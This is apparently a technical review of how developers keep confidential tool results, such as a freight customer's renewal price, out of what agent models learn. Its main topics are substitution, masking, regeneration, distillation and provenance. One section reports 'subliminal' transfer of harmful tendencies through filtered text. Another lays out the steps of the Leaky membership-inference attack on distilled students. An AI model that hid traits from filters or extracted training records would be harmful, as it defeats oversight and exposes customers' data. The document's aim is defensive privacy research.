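Invented values may break rules that real values follow. Ju and colleagues built 99,094 altered question-and-answer examples by replacing names throughout each passage. When "Chicago" became "Amritsar", the results included "Amritsar, Illinois" and "the Amritsar White Sox". All 200 examples in a sample passed the automatic checks, because the checks only confirmed that the new name was present, the old one was gone and the length was reasonable. The pseudo-word generator can also produce impossible times, such as "7:66 PM" in place of "4:56 PM".

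If the task also gives Halden Freight's 193 trucks and the rate of 250 per truck, an invented price of 61,900 would teach the model that 193 × 250 = 61,900. The developer has to change the fleet to, say, 212 trucks and recalculate the price as 53,000, then update any tax, discount or total that depends on it. Jathanna's generator keeps values consistent within a single field, by producing card numbers with valid check digits, but rules that connect several fields need separate code.

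*COFFEQA* (2026) prompts a language model to rewrite a passage so that it supports a different answer, changing only the answer and the references that depend on it grammatically. This should produce smoother text than replacing exact strings, but the model could miss an occurrence or change something it shouldn't.

Substitution is harder in program code because later results depend on earlier values. If a coding agent reads a price table, writes a function and runs a test that expects 48,250, changing the number in the table makes the stored result "1 test passed" false. Even if the developer also changes the test, the recorded file sizes, checksums and error messages still match the old version.

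Substitution does not work on free text. Ju and colleagues discarded 43.3 percent of their source examples, most often because the answer was a description or a common noun and their software found no name to replace. A customer's account of why a delivery failed poses the same problem.

Invented values can also match a real person's name or telephone number. Borrowing values from other records guarantees a match with real data, since it would assign one customer's real price to another. Shaaban and Elmahallawy therefore generate new values and redraw any that share a word with the personal data in their records. After 50 attempts, 1,877 Faker values still shared a word, mostly common ones such as state names and email domains, while no pseudo-word did. The check covers only their own dataset, so it can't rule out a match with someone outside it. Pseudo-words and email domains reserved for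 examples reduce that risk but are less realistic.

Finally, the model may learn the invented values as facts. A model trained repeatedly on a price of 61,900 for Halden Freight could give that figure when the database is unavailable, and an employee would have no reason to doubt it. Replacing the customer's name and drawing a new price each time the example is repeated both make this less likely. Public facts need more care, because the name often has to stay for the task to make sense. If the log includes a lookup of the capital of France, the developer should keep "Paris", since it isn't confidential.

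### When to run the task again

Editing a log is safe only if the agent and its tools would have done the same things with the invented value. That depends on how the rest of the run uses it:

| Use of the value | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| The agent only copies it | Edit every occurrence |
| The agent compares it with a limit | Edit if the invented value falls on the same side; otherwise run the task again |
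| The agent calculates with it by a known formula | Recalculate everything that depends on it, or run the task again |
| Another tool searches, executes or tests with it | Run the task again, unless a program can reproduce that tool's result |

With a price of 31,500, editing the log fails at line 4 because the comparison comes out the other way. The escalation in line 5 and the receipt in line 6 should then not have happened, and the log doesn't record what the agent would have done instead. The developer can put an invented customer with that price into a test copy of the database and let the agent handle the renewal. If the prices for these new runs don't depend on Halden Freight's, the agent's decisions no longer reveal anything about Halden Freight either.

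Running a task again takes more compute and requires a working copy of every tool involved. The agent may fail, or take a different route and leave out whatever made the original log worth keeping, so someone has to check the new run before training on it. If the developer can't copy a live website or a licensed service, a simulator can supply the replies, but the new log will be only as consistent as the simulator.

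## How models learn to approximate tools that compute

If a developer changes Halden Freight's fleet from 193 trucks to 212 and recalculates the price as 53,000, the log no longer contains the real price, but it still contains a correct multiplication. Invented values can keep a model from learning the real facts, but not the computation, because every log with consistent values is another example of it.

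A model can internalize a tool whose results follow from the model's input. Examples include calculators, code interpreters, and programs that read the text in an image or turn a chart into a table.

### A multiplication with its result hidden

Suppose the renewal task gives the number of trucks and the rate, and the agent works out the price with a calculator. A developer hides the calculator's reply but leaves the rest of the log alone:

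| Kind of text | Content | Target? |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Prepare the renewal: 193 trucks at 250 each. Any price above 40,000 needs a manager's approval. | No |
| Tool call | Calculate 193 × 250. | Yes |
| Observation | [RESULT_1] | No |
| Reasoning | 48,250 is above 40,000, so a manager has to approve this. | Yes |

Training now pushes the model to write 48,250 without having seen it. The model can lower its loss by memorizing the figure or by multiplying 193 by 250. Across thousands of logs about different fleets, it would have to memorize a separate figure for each fleet, but it could use the same procedure for all of them.

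By contrast, a model can only memorize the price in the customer database. Testing on new examples therefore distinguishes the two kinds of absorption, because a model that has learned to multiply will also be right about a fleet it has never seen, while one that has memorized prices will not.

A model may memorize a hidden result instead of learning to compute it, as models did with the binary codes and the applicants' portal numbers. Models are probably most likely to internalize a tool whose computation is slightly harder than what they can already do. A large current model can already multiply 193 by 250, so it would learn little from this log. A program that predicts the toxicity of chemicals might be too hard to learn from a few hundred logs.

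### Measuring what a model takes over from its tools

Cui and colleagues measured internalization for tools that work on images. They began with "repairable" questions, which the model answers wrongly on its own but correctly with the tool's output. To find out whether the tool had supplied a computation or new information, they shrank each image as the model does before reading it, enlarged it again and ran the tool on this degraded copy. They called a question computation-bound if the tool's output still led to the right answer, since the evidence must have been in the model's input, and information-bound if the output no longer helped.

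They then trained one model by reinforcement learning with tools and another on the same data without them, starting from the same weights. The internalization rate is the share of repairable questions that the tool-trained model answers correctly without its tools and the other model gets wrong. Comparing the two models excludes improvement from practising on the questions.

For computation-bound questions, the rate peaked at about 0.19 near step 163 and fell to 0.14 by the end of training. For information-bound questions, it stayed at about 0.02. With higher-resolution images but the same tool and questions, the model internalized the information-bound questions almost as well as the computation-bound ones, so the limit had been the detail in the images.

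These models seem to have learned to do part of their tools' work, although their training was not designed to teach them this. It rewarded correct answers and let them use tools throughout. The accuracy gain from using tools fell from 6.4 percentage points at step 125 to 3.6 points later, as one would expect if the model needed its tools less.

The 0.14 may be too high, though. Any two training runs will disagree on some questions by chance, and the rate counts only the disagreements that favour the tool-trained model. Cui and colleagues treat 0.02 as the noise level, but it comes from questions that neither model could see well enough to answer. Chance differences should be more common on questions that both models could answer. A better baseline would be the share of computation-bound questions that one model trained without tools gets right and a second such model gets wrong.

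### Replacing the tool on purpose

Tool-to-Self aims to have a model internalize what its tools do. The base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, has three tools, which read text, convert charts into tables and locate objects. Cui and colleagues keep only training examples in which the model can see the evidence, and they raise the image resolution when that is enough to make a question computation-bound.

Training starts with supervised fine-tuning on tool-use trajectories, with a small additional loss for predicting what the tool returned. Reinforcement learning follows. At first every tool call runs normally, but the probability that a call runs falls steadily to zero over the first 500 of 600 steps. When the training program withholds a result, the model has to write the observation itself and continue from there. The real tool still runs out of the model's sight, and its output is used to score the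 invented one:

reward = score for the answer + 0.5 × average similarity between invented and real observations.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and the model's two invented observations have similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the real ones. With the average similarity weighted by 0.5, the reward is 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 1.35. A wrong answer with the same observations still earns 0.35, so the model is rewarded for imitating the tool even when this doesn't lead to a correct answer. Another loss moves the model towards the predictions it would make if it could see the real result.

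After this training, the model averaged 74.3 without any tools, compared with 70.8 for reinforcement learning that never used them. The original model averages 69.9 on the same calculation. On four of the tests, the scores were:

| Test | Original model | Trained without tools | Tool-to-Self, tools removed | Best tool-using model compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading charts (ChartQA) | 84.5 | 85.3 | 86.9 | 85.5 |
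| Reading text (OCRBench) | 69.7 | 75.1 | 81.2 | 88.2 |
| Finding small details (V*) | 78.5 | 73.3 | 85.2 | 88.2 |
| Very large images (HR-Bench-8K) | 68.5 | 70.4 | 74.0 | 73.8 |

Without tools, the model matched or beat the tool-using models on two of these tests. Those models came from other groups and had different training data, so the last column is only a rough guide. The model also kept its lead over the original on three tests when both had up to 256 attempts at each question, which suggests it had gained a new ability rather than just learned to use an old one more reliably.

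For someone trying to prevent internalization, the most useful results come from removing parts of the method:

| Version | Internalization rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.42 | 74.3 |
| No loss on tool outputs during fine-tuning | 0.18 | 71.5 |
| No reward for imitating the tool | 0.30 | 73.0 |
| No training towards the predictions made with the real result | 0.35 | 73.6 |
| Neither of the previous two | 0.16 | 72.1 |
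| Tools withdrawn all at once at step 250 | 0.27 | 72.5 |
| A charge for each tool call instead of withdrawal | 0.13 | 71.9 |

Hiding the results had little effect by itself. When the tools were withdrawn and the answer was the only training signal during reinforcement learning, the rate was 0.16, close to the 0.14 for ordinary tool use. It rose to 0.42 when the training signal also included the hidden results.

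A stored log with a placeholder can do the same. In the multiplication example, the line after the placeholder contains the calculator's answer, and the model is trained to predict it.

### The claim that most gains don't need the tool

Papers on visual tools, including those by Cui and colleagues and Shao and colleagues, often cite a finding that over 70 percent of the gains from training models to crop and enlarge images come from abilities that don't need the tool. The original experiments don't support the conclusion that models absorb most of what such a tool provides, though the finding could easily be read that way.

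The finding comes from Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* They trained two vision-language models with a cropping tool and tested 21 versions of each, saved at intervals during training, with and without the tool. Their analysis, which they call MED, rests on an identity:

change in accuracy with the tool = change in accuracy without it + change in the gap between the two.

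They plotted both terms on the right over the course of training and added up their absolute values. The gap made up 30 percent of the total for one model and 22 percent for the other, and accuracy without the tool made up the rest. For the second model, accuracy improved faster without the tool than with it, so the change in the gap was negative and the 22 percent is not a share of a gain.

When Ma and colleagues repeated the training without the tool, the first model reached a tool-free accuracy of 64.4 percent, compared with 63.6 percent after training with the tool. The second reached 67.8 percent, compared with 68.1 percent. Practice on the questions is enough to explain nearly all of the tool-free improvement, and these averages provide no evidence that the models learned anything from the tool.

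This is compatible with the internalization rates in Tool-to-Self, because two models can have the same average and still get different questions right. But it is a reason to be cautious about the 0.14. Cropping may also be a poor tool for studying absorption, since it often returns nothing useful. Shao and colleagues cite an earlier finding that only 57 percent of crops contained the object in question.

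### Removing written guidance from the context

The closest evidence from text concerns skills, which are written instructions that an agent loads into its context for a particular kind of task. Developers who want a model to work without its skills can leave them in the training input, or remove them and keep the steps that depend on them. Although a skill is not a tool result, developers who want to hide a calculator's output face the same choice.

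Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, compared the two directly. They collected successful runs by agents that had a skill in context, then fine-tuned the same models on those runs with the skill either kept or removed. The targets were identical. These are the success rates in percent for a model with 4 billion parameters, tested without the skill:

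| Training | Household tasks | Online shopping | Grid puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4 | 6.8 | 2.0 |
| Skill kept in the input | 76.3 | 35.4 | 5.25 |
| Skill removed from the input | 83.9 | 39.2 | 13.25 |

Removing the skill made the model better at working without it on every test, and also in a 9B model. The difference was larger when the researchers trained only a small adapter. In that setup, the 4B model scored 51.8 on household tasks with the skill kept and 80.3 with it removed.

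However, the model still absorbed much of the guidance when the skill stayed in the input throughout training. To separate the effect of the guidance from that of ordinary practice, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the 4B model on 773 successful household runs that it had produced without any skill, and it scored 54.7. With the same number of guided runs, it scored 71.5 when the skill stayed in the input and 82.5 when the skill was removed. The model learns from the agent's actions, and good advice about where to look for a lamp shapes those actions in many runs, whereas a random code is useful only in the one log it belongs to.

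Removing the skill led the fully fine-tuned models to refer to guidance that wasn't there, with phrases like "according to the skills", in between 12.2 and 46.0 percent of test runs. An agent trained on logs with hidden calculator results might similarly claim to have used the calculator. Asking the original agent not to mention its skill raised the share of its household runs with such references from 38.9 to 51.9 percent, partly because it began to cite that instruction.

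The researchers eliminated most of these references by excluding the sentences that contained them from the loss. This reduced the share of affected runs by 72.5 to 94.6 percent, and the models succeeded about as often as before. The result is useful to anyone who wants internalization, but for prevention it means that deleting every mention of a tool from a log can leave the model just as able to work without the tool.

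In *SKILL0*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) gradually withdrew skills during reinforcement learning. A model with 3 billion parameters started with six files of guidance for household tasks, then had at most three and finally none. At each stage it kept only the files that still improved its results. Its success rate was 86.3 percent with the skills and 87.9 percent without them. When the model had all the files throughout training, removing them afterwards lowered its success rate by 12.3 points. Constant access had left the model dependent on the text, which is what a developer would want if it might later need to withdraw a tool. A follow-up, *SKILLC* (2026), compares runs with and without the skill and gives more credit to success without it.

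### Learning a tool's manual

Developers also train models to use tools without needing the documentation. This puts knowledge of the tools into the weights, but not the computation the tools perform.

In *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning*, Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues (2026) trained small models to plan with 23 tools for managing industrial equipment. A teacher model read the full tool catalogue, about 2,200 tokens long, and wrote training examples. The student models trained on about 1,700 of these examples without the catalogue. The researchers scored each plan from 0 to 1 by how well its tools matched those in a reference plan. Before training, one model scored 0 without the catalogue and 0.47 with it. After training, it scored 0.64 without the catalogue. Part of the improvement over 0.47 may come from learning how to lay out a plan, but the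 rise from 0 shows that the model had stored the tools' names and functions in its weights.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TInR*, give each tool its own token and train the model to predict the token from the documentation and the documentation from the token. The second task makes the documentation a training target, which a supplier of licensed software might object to. The trained agent still calls the real tools and reads their outputs. On a set of tools outside its training data, it got 26.0 percent of calls exactly right, compared with 22.0 percent for the best earlier method.

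A model learning a tool's manual is a smaller concern than it learning the tool's computation, because withdrawing the tool still removes the ability. A model that knows how to call a toxicity predictor can't predict toxicity without it, though it still knows what to ask for if someone restores access.

### Execution traces

An execution trace records each step a program takes, including intermediate values. A model trained with traces as targets is learning to compute what the interpreter computes. Traces also make this easier to learn because they divide a hard computation into easy ones. For 193 × 250, a trace might contain 193 × 200 = 38,600, then 193 × 50 = 9,650, then the sum. Hiding only the final answer, 48,250, would leave the intermediate steps in the log for the model to learn from.

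The evidence on how much this matters is indirect. Some of Shemla and colleagues' training examples contain execution traces, but their tests scored only the plans, so we can't tell whether the student models learned to predict any results. The ActObs experiments are more informative, because models became better at predicting new terminal output only when such output was in the loss. Much terminal output is formatting, so better prediction doesn't prove that a model can work out a program's results without running it. The experiments do suggest that leaving a computing tool's output in the loss teaches a model to imitate the tool, and that a loss mask removes this pressure.

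### Hiding results without teaching the computation

Developers who hide a tool's results and keep the steps that depend on them are following much the same recipe as developers who want internalization. What they can do instead depends on which part of the log they are willing to change:

| Treatment of the log | How the model can lower its loss | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Result visible and in the loss | Compute the result | Better prediction of terminal output |
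| Result hidden, later steps kept | Compute or memorize the result | More success without the skill when training removes it |
| Result visible but masked from the loss | Copy the result | Little memorization of visible codes, but partial absorption of visible skills |
| Result hidden, later steps removed | No need for the result | None |
| Tool's input hidden, result visible but masked | Copy the result | Rate of about 0.02 for information-bound images |

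For a calculator, the best-supported choice is to keep the result visible to the model but mask it from the training loss. The model can copy 48,250 into its reasoning, and the canary experiments suggest that it learns little from copying. Masking is less reliable for a tool that gives advice, because the agent's later actions follow that advice. If a calculator's result is confidential, the developer can use invented inputs and recalculate everything, as long as the new result stays visible.

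Removing the steps that depend on a tool's output should work in principle, but developers have to remove decisions as well as numbers. If a developer deletes every price from logs in which the rate is always 250, agents in the remaining logs still escalate when a fleet has more than 160 trucks, and a model can learn that rule without producing any prices. Removing the escalations too would also remove most of what a model could learn from the logs.

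The dependent steps are hard to find in long logs. Liu and colleagues' detector relies partly on a measure that might help. The measure is the difference between the log probabilities the original model assigns to a token with and without the hidden text in its context. If the model assigns a digit a probability of 0.99 with the calculator's reply in context and 0.01 without it, the difference is 4.6, and the digit clearly depends on the reply. They designed the detector to find references to skills, so it would need testing on tool results.

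Another untested option is to show the model wrong results during training. If the calculator's visible reply to 193 × 250 is a different random number in each log, and the later steps agree with it, the model can predict those steps correctly by copying the reply but not by multiplying. Question-answering models learned to follow the text in a similar way when they were trained on altered passages. The obvious drawback is that the agent would pass on a calculator's mistakes without noticing them.

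Hiding the tool's input may be the best option for a hazardous ability. The agent could send the toxicity predictor a reference number, and a separate program would look up the compound, so that the logs never connect a chemical structure with a result. The low rate for information-bound questions supports this, although that evidence comes from images. The protection fails if a model can recover the input. The compound's name elsewhere in the log could be enough for the model to recall the structure, and an image too blurred for one model may be clear to the next model trained on the same logs.

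With any of these measures, a developer can check for internalization by training a second model on the same tasks without the tool, then testing both on new inputs with no tool available. A third model, trained like the second but with a different random seed, would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

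## Regenerating the teacher's responses without the sensitive content

Invented values can't stand in for a customer's complaint or a contract clause. For text like that, a developer can ask the teacher to write a new response without the sensitive content and train the student on it. The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer gives the teacher the task, with or without the tool result.
2. The teacher writes a new response that omits the sensitive content, generalizes it or refers to where it is stored.
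3. A person or a program checks that the content is gone and that the response still does the job.
4. The student trains on the responses that pass.

For Halden Freight, an answer that omits the price would be "I have sent the renewal to a manager for approval." A generalized answer would be "The renewal price is above the limit, so I have sent it to a manager." This reveals nothing more than the escalation does. An answer that refers to the price would be "The renewal price is in the customer's record. I have sent it to a manager." The tool call in line 5 also contains 48,250, so it needs the same treatment. The teacher could pass the ticket system a record number instead of the amount, if that system can look the amount up.

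The developer should also redact the price from the database's reply in the student's input. If the reply still shows 48,250 but the target answer omits it, the student learns to withhold prices from employees. The developer should add some logs with invented prices so that the student still learns to report them.

### Rewriting, regenerating and discarding

A developer can get a clean response in three ways, and each loses something different:

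| Method | What the teacher has in context | Likely answer | What the answer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the finished response | The whole original log | The renewal price is above the limit, so I have sent it to a manager. | The figure |
| Regenerate from a redacted context | The task and "Renewal price: [REDACTED]" | I can't see the price. If it is above 40,000, a manager has to approve it. | The figure and the decision |
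| Sample many responses and discard those that leak | The task and the price | I have sent the renewal to a manager for approval. | The figure and the reason |

Rewriting keeps the original decisions, but the rewriting model sees the price and may reveal it in another form, such as "just over 48,000". Two studies of mathematical hints suggest how often this happens. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a large language model turn worked solutions into short hints and told it not to reveal the answer. A text search found no answers in the hints. A closer audit of 1,200 problems, done with a language model's help, found that 1.42 percent of the hints naming a strategy gave the answer away in other words, compared with 0.08 percent of those giving only the problem's category. When a much smaller model wrote the hints, 4.17 percent of those naming a strategy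 revealed the answer. In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Shrestha and Tessier (2026) removed 55 of 4,953 abstract hints, or about 1 percent, for revealing the answer.

A teacher that regenerates its response from a redacted context can't copy the price, although it might know the price from its own training. The developer only has to find the price in the database's reply, where it sits in a labelled field, rather than in a finished response, where it could appear anywhere and in any wording. Redaction also removes the information the teacher needs to make its decision, which the developer can restore by adding "above the limit" to the redacted reply.

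Discarding responses that contain the sensitive value works badly when a good answer normally includes it. Suppose that 95 percent of the teacher's responses state the price and the filter catches 99 percent of those. Out of 10,000 responses, the filter keeps the 500 that omit the price and misses 95 that state it, so 16 percent of the training set still contains the price. The 500 clean responses are also unrepresentative, because they come from runs in which the teacher failed to tell the employee the price. Discarding is better suited to content that responses mention only occasionally, such as the contact's email address.

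With any of the three, the new response should still make the tool calls, because a student easily loses the habit. In *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (ReAct is the common pattern of alternating reasoning with tool calls), Kong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model under a teacher that solved mathematics problems in plain text. After training, the student tried to use an available code interpreter in 14.4 percent of runs, down from 70.4 percent before. The change did no harm in mathematics, where accuracy rose from 16.7 to 38.0 percent, but a support agent that stopped looking up prices would have to make them up.

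### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Text that passes a content filter can still transmit a teacher's traits to a student. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded every response that contained anything except numbers in the required format, then fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, this copy named the owl more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. Number sequences from a teacher with harmful tendencies also passed on some of those tendencies.

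The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student had different base models, which suggests that the numbers contained no message about owls that any reader could decode. Cloud and colleagues prove a related result for a teacher made by slightly updating the student's starting weights. One small training step towards that teacher's outputs, on any input, can't move the student's weights away from the teacher's and will generally move them closer.

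*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect and traced it to a few tokens where teachers with different preferences would have produced different output. Leaving those tokens out of the loss removed most of the transfer, and paraphrasing the prompts was usually enough to suppress it.

These language-model experiments concern dispositions, such as a liking for an animal or a tendency to give harmful advice. They don't show that a student can pick up an arbitrary fact like 48,250 from unrelated text. There is some reason to doubt that it would, because a fondness for owls may slightly affect a teacher's choices in many contexts, while a customer's price should hardly affect what the teacher writes on other subjects. However, the owl preference was only an instruction in the teacher's context, which is also where an agent keeps its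 tool results. A developer could test this by putting a canary in the teacher's context, having the teacher write about something else, and measuring the student's exposure. Until someone does, using a teacher with a different base model from the student's is a simple precaution.

### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

Clean text offers much less protection if the student also learns from the teacher's probabilities, because in on-policy distillation these can depend on privileged information. For a task x, a response y written by the student and a reference r that only the teacher has, Lu and colleagues write the loss at position t in *Leaky Students* as

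lossₜ = Σ q(v | x, r, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) log [ q(v | x, r, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / p(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ],

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, q is the teacher's probability and p the student's.

Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of these methods, work out the resulting update. For each token, the slope of the loss with respect to the student's score is proportional to p − q. Training therefore raises every token that the teacher rates more highly than the student does, including tokens that nobody wrote. Suppose the student has written "The renewal price is" and goes on with "above the limit", while the teacher has the database's reply in context:

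| Possible next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Push on the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| above | 0.70 | 0.30 | Down by 0.40 |
| 48 | 0.001 | 0.60 | Up by 0.599 |

The response contains no price and would pass any filter, yet the update teaches the student to begin the price.

Two common variants weaken this effect. One caps each token's term in the sum so that no single token dominates. The term for "48" is 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.001), or about 3.8. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) uses a cap of 0.05. The capped term stays at 0.05 even if the student's probability for "48" rises a little, so it doesn't train the student towards the price. This is an inference from the formula. Nobody designed the cap to protect data, and Lu and colleagues also clipped their loss and still measured leakage.

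The other variant, which Kong and colleagues use, scores only the token that the student wrote. Here "above" gets a score of ln(0.30 / 0.70) = −0.85 and becomes less likely. Training directly changes the probability of the price only when the student writes "48", about once in a thousand attempts.

The privileged information may be a tool result. Robert and Qader describe Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which the student writes a program, the environment runs it, and a teacher scores the program again with the error message in its context. If the message quotes a customer's record, that record influences the student's update.

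A developer can close this route by redacting the reference from the teacher's context as well. The student could still learn from a larger teacher. But in self-distillation, where the teacher is a copy of the student, the reference may be the only difference between them. Zhang and colleagues point out that without it, and with the same prompt and settings, the two models' predictions would be identical and the initial loss would be zero.

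### Finding out which records the teacher used

Lu and colleagues' attack on distilled students, called Leaky, tests in four steps whether training used a record that the attacker already has:

1. Sample eight responses from the trained student, giving it the question and the reference answer.
2. Compute the log probability of each token under the student and under eight comparison models trained without the record. All of them now get only the question and the preceding tokens.
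3. At each token, subtract the highest of the eight comparison values from the student's value.
4. Average these gaps, counting negative ones at only 4 percent of their size.

Using the highest comparison value removes changes that any similar training would have caused. In one mathematics experiment, only about 7 percent of tokens had a positive gap. Of the tokens with the largest gaps, about 83 percent came from records used in training, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

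The simplest existing attack checks whether the student assigns the reference answer an unusually high probability. On that student, it scored an AUROC of 0.516, barely better than guessing, while Leaky scored 0.916. An audit that measured only how well a student reproduces the hidden reference would have found nothing wrong. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1 percent of unused records, Leaky identified between 21 and 74 percent of the training records, depending on the student.

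Withholding token probabilities from users doesn't prevent the attack. A version that needs only the student's most likely next token averaged about 0.75 over the fifteen students and required roughly 4,000 to 8,200 queries per record. A student trained by self-distillation leaked less than one trained with a separate, larger teacher, with AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.88 respectively after 100 steps.

As a defence, Lu and colleagues trained a small adapter instead of all the weights. The gains are in percentage points over the untrained model:

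| Task | AUROC, all weights | AUROC, adapter | Gain, all weights | Gain, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.92 | 0.65 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Medical questions | 0.97 | 0.79 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Programming | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The adapter reduced both the leakage and the benefit of training. With differential privacy added, the attack did no better than chance, but training raised scores by only 1.7 points in mathematics and hardly at all in the other two subjects.

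An attacker could try to recover an unknown price by testing many candidates and seeing which scored highest. Lu and colleagues tested only genuine pairs of questions and answers, so we can't tell from their results whether that would work.

### What the student gains from the teacher's reference

The developer can leave out the reference if it contributes little to what the student learns. Several 2026 experiments suggest that it contributes less than expected in mathematics.

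Shrestha and Tessier trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model by self-distillation and averaged its scores on four mathematics tests. The model scored 35.6 before this training. The student reached 59.5 when its teacher had the correct solution and 67.6 when the teacher had the solution to a different problem. When the teacher used its "thinking" mode, which is meant for extended reasoning, the student reached 59.4 if the teacher had the correct solution and 60.3 if it had none.

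To see what the student had learned, they split the difference between teacher and student into two parts:

log T − log S = (log T − log N) + (log N − log S),

where T is the teacher's probability with the reference, N is its probability without it, and S is the student's. Only the first bracket depends on the reference. The student's predictions moved more in the direction of the base model's own thinking mode than in the direction of that bracket. Self-distillation seems to have drawn out abilities that the model already had.

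Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Distillation without any reference raised its score by 1.8 points, compared with 1.7 when the teacher was given a wrong answer and 3.1 when it was given a polished solution. The polished solution's advantage over no reference was not statistically significant after they corrected for testing six kinds of reference. But in SmolLM3, a model from another family, a complete reasoning trace added 2 points halfway through training.

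That exception matters because most of these results come from Qwen models. Robert and Qader warn that even a random training signal can raise a Qwen model's scores, but they did not see this effect in two other model families. They also note that a popular competition test has only thirty questions, so one changed answer moves a single-attempt score by more than three points. Also, a capable student can work out the solution to a mathematics problem from the problem itself, but it cannot work out Halden Freight's price from the task.

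Giving the teacher a reference can also do harm. Shrestha and Tessier cite a finding by Kaur and colleagues that distilling from a teacher with privileged information can make reasoning models worse by suppressing verification and self-correction. This is plausible because a teacher that already has the answer is likely to assign low probability to phrases such as "wait, let me check". An agent trained this way might stop comparing the price with the limit before it acts.

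Zhang and colleagues found the suppression but doubt that it explains the damage. With every kind of reference, the teacher gave words such as "wait" and "check" lower probabilities than the student did. This happened both on short direct answers, where training helped, and on long reasoned ones, where training with the same references made the student worse than it was before training. Relaxing the loss on those words barely changed how often the student used them.

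A compromise is to give the teacher partial or abstract information. Tian and colleagues compared five kinds of reference in self-distillation. The scores are averages over three competition tests:

| What the teacher has besides the problem | 1.7B student | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 43.9 | 63.4 | 66.7 |
| Name of a strategy | 40.8 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| A way of framing the problem | 42.8 | 64.8 | 66.9 |
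| Category of the problem | 43.6 | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| Final answer only | 42.1 | 63.6 | 66.8 |
| No training | 35.9 | 60.3 | 62.1 |

The two larger students did slightly better with each kind of hint than with the full solution. The hints averaged between 18 and 39 tokens, compared with 657 for the solutions. Most of the differences are small, and the table shows one run per cell, with the best checkpoint chosen separately for each test. But repeating the framing and category conditions with three random seeds again gave average gains over the full solution for both larger students.

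Shrestha and Tessier list other proposals, including adjusting how much of the reference the teacher gets, distilling only where the student has made an identified error, and removing reference-dependent shortcuts from the teacher's signal. All aim to improve performance. For privacy, the abstract hint is the most useful because it keeps the secret out of the teacher's probabilities from the start. In the Halden Freight case, the teacher would get "the price is above the limit" instead of 48,250, and that hint is enough to supervise the escalation.

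### Masking parts of the teacher's feedback

A developer could instead leave the price in the teacher's context and delete the feedback that depends on it. The split used by Shrestha and Tessier suggests a way to do this, by masking every token whose probability under the teacher changes a lot when the reference is removed. Nobody has tested this as a privacy measure, and experiments by Kong and colleagues show that a selective mask can go badly wrong.

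Their masks had a different purpose. Training a student on simulated household tasks had cut its success rate on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, from 41.5 to 6.6 percent. An agent in the household simulation gets new information by acting, but a customer-service agent often has to ask for it and wait. The trained student would ask for the customer's user ID and, in the same turn, look up an example ID from the tool's documentation. Its teacher almost never did this, so the student hadn't simply copied the fault.

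Kong and colleagues then repeated the household training for 20 updates with some of the teacher's feedback removed. Without a mask, this shorter training left customer-service success at 11.5 percent. These are the success rates with four of the masks:

| Feedback removed | Household tasks | Customer service |
|---|---|---|
| The 5 percent of tokens that the teacher's own reinforcement learning had made least likely relative to before | 76.6 | 29.9 |
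| Markers that open and close a tool call | 76.3 | 4.9 |
| Whole tool calls | 79.7 | 3.0 |
| All negative feedback | 80.0 | 3.6 |

With all negative feedback removed, the student could only learn that a token was better than it had estimated, never that one was worse. In the customer-service test, it made 8,573 well-formed tool calls, of which 7,531 named tools that did not exist, such as "call_tool" and "action". These calls occurred in 726 of the 800 runs. The unmasked student also did badly at customer service, so the mask can't explain the whole decline. The mask also removed nearly nine-tenths of the feedback by total strength, so it is hard to tell how much of its effect came from removing negative feedback in particular and how much from removing so much feedback.

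Masking only the markers around tool calls caused a different fault, invalid formatting, in 4,424 of 15,441 calls. When the mask covered whole calls, only 33 of 11,905 had this fault.

None of this showed in the household scores. A developer who masked feedback to protect customer data and then tested the agent only on tasks like those in training could miss the damage. The test should include unfamiliar tools and count calls to tools the agent doesn't have.

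## Tracking which spans of an agent log came from a tool

Developers have to know which parts of a log contain tool output before they can mask, replace or regenerate anything. This is easy for line 3 of the Halden Freight trajectory, because the program that runs the agent inserted the database's reply there. It is harder for lines 4, 5 and 7, where the model mixed the database's content with the employee's instructions and its own words.

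### What a provenance record contains

A provenance tag labels a span of a log with the source it came from. For cleaning training data, the record also needs the sensitivity of the content and its derivation, meaning how the content got from the source into the span. Here are the main spans of the Halden Freight trajectory:

| Line | Span | Source | Sensitivity | Derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
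| 1 | 40,000 | Employee | Internal | Original |
| 2 | Halden Freight | Line 1 | Customer name | Copied |
| 3 | r.moen@halden.example | Database | Personal | Original |
| 3 | 48,250 | Database | Confidential | Original |
| 4 | 48,250 | Line 3 | Confidential | Copied |
| 4 | "above 40,000, so a manager has to approve this" | Lines 1 and 3 | Confidential | Worked out |
| 5 | The choice to escalate | Lines 1 and 3 | Confidential | Worked out |
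| 5 | 48,250 | Line 3 | Confidential | Copied |
| 6 | Escalation received | Ticket system | None | Original |
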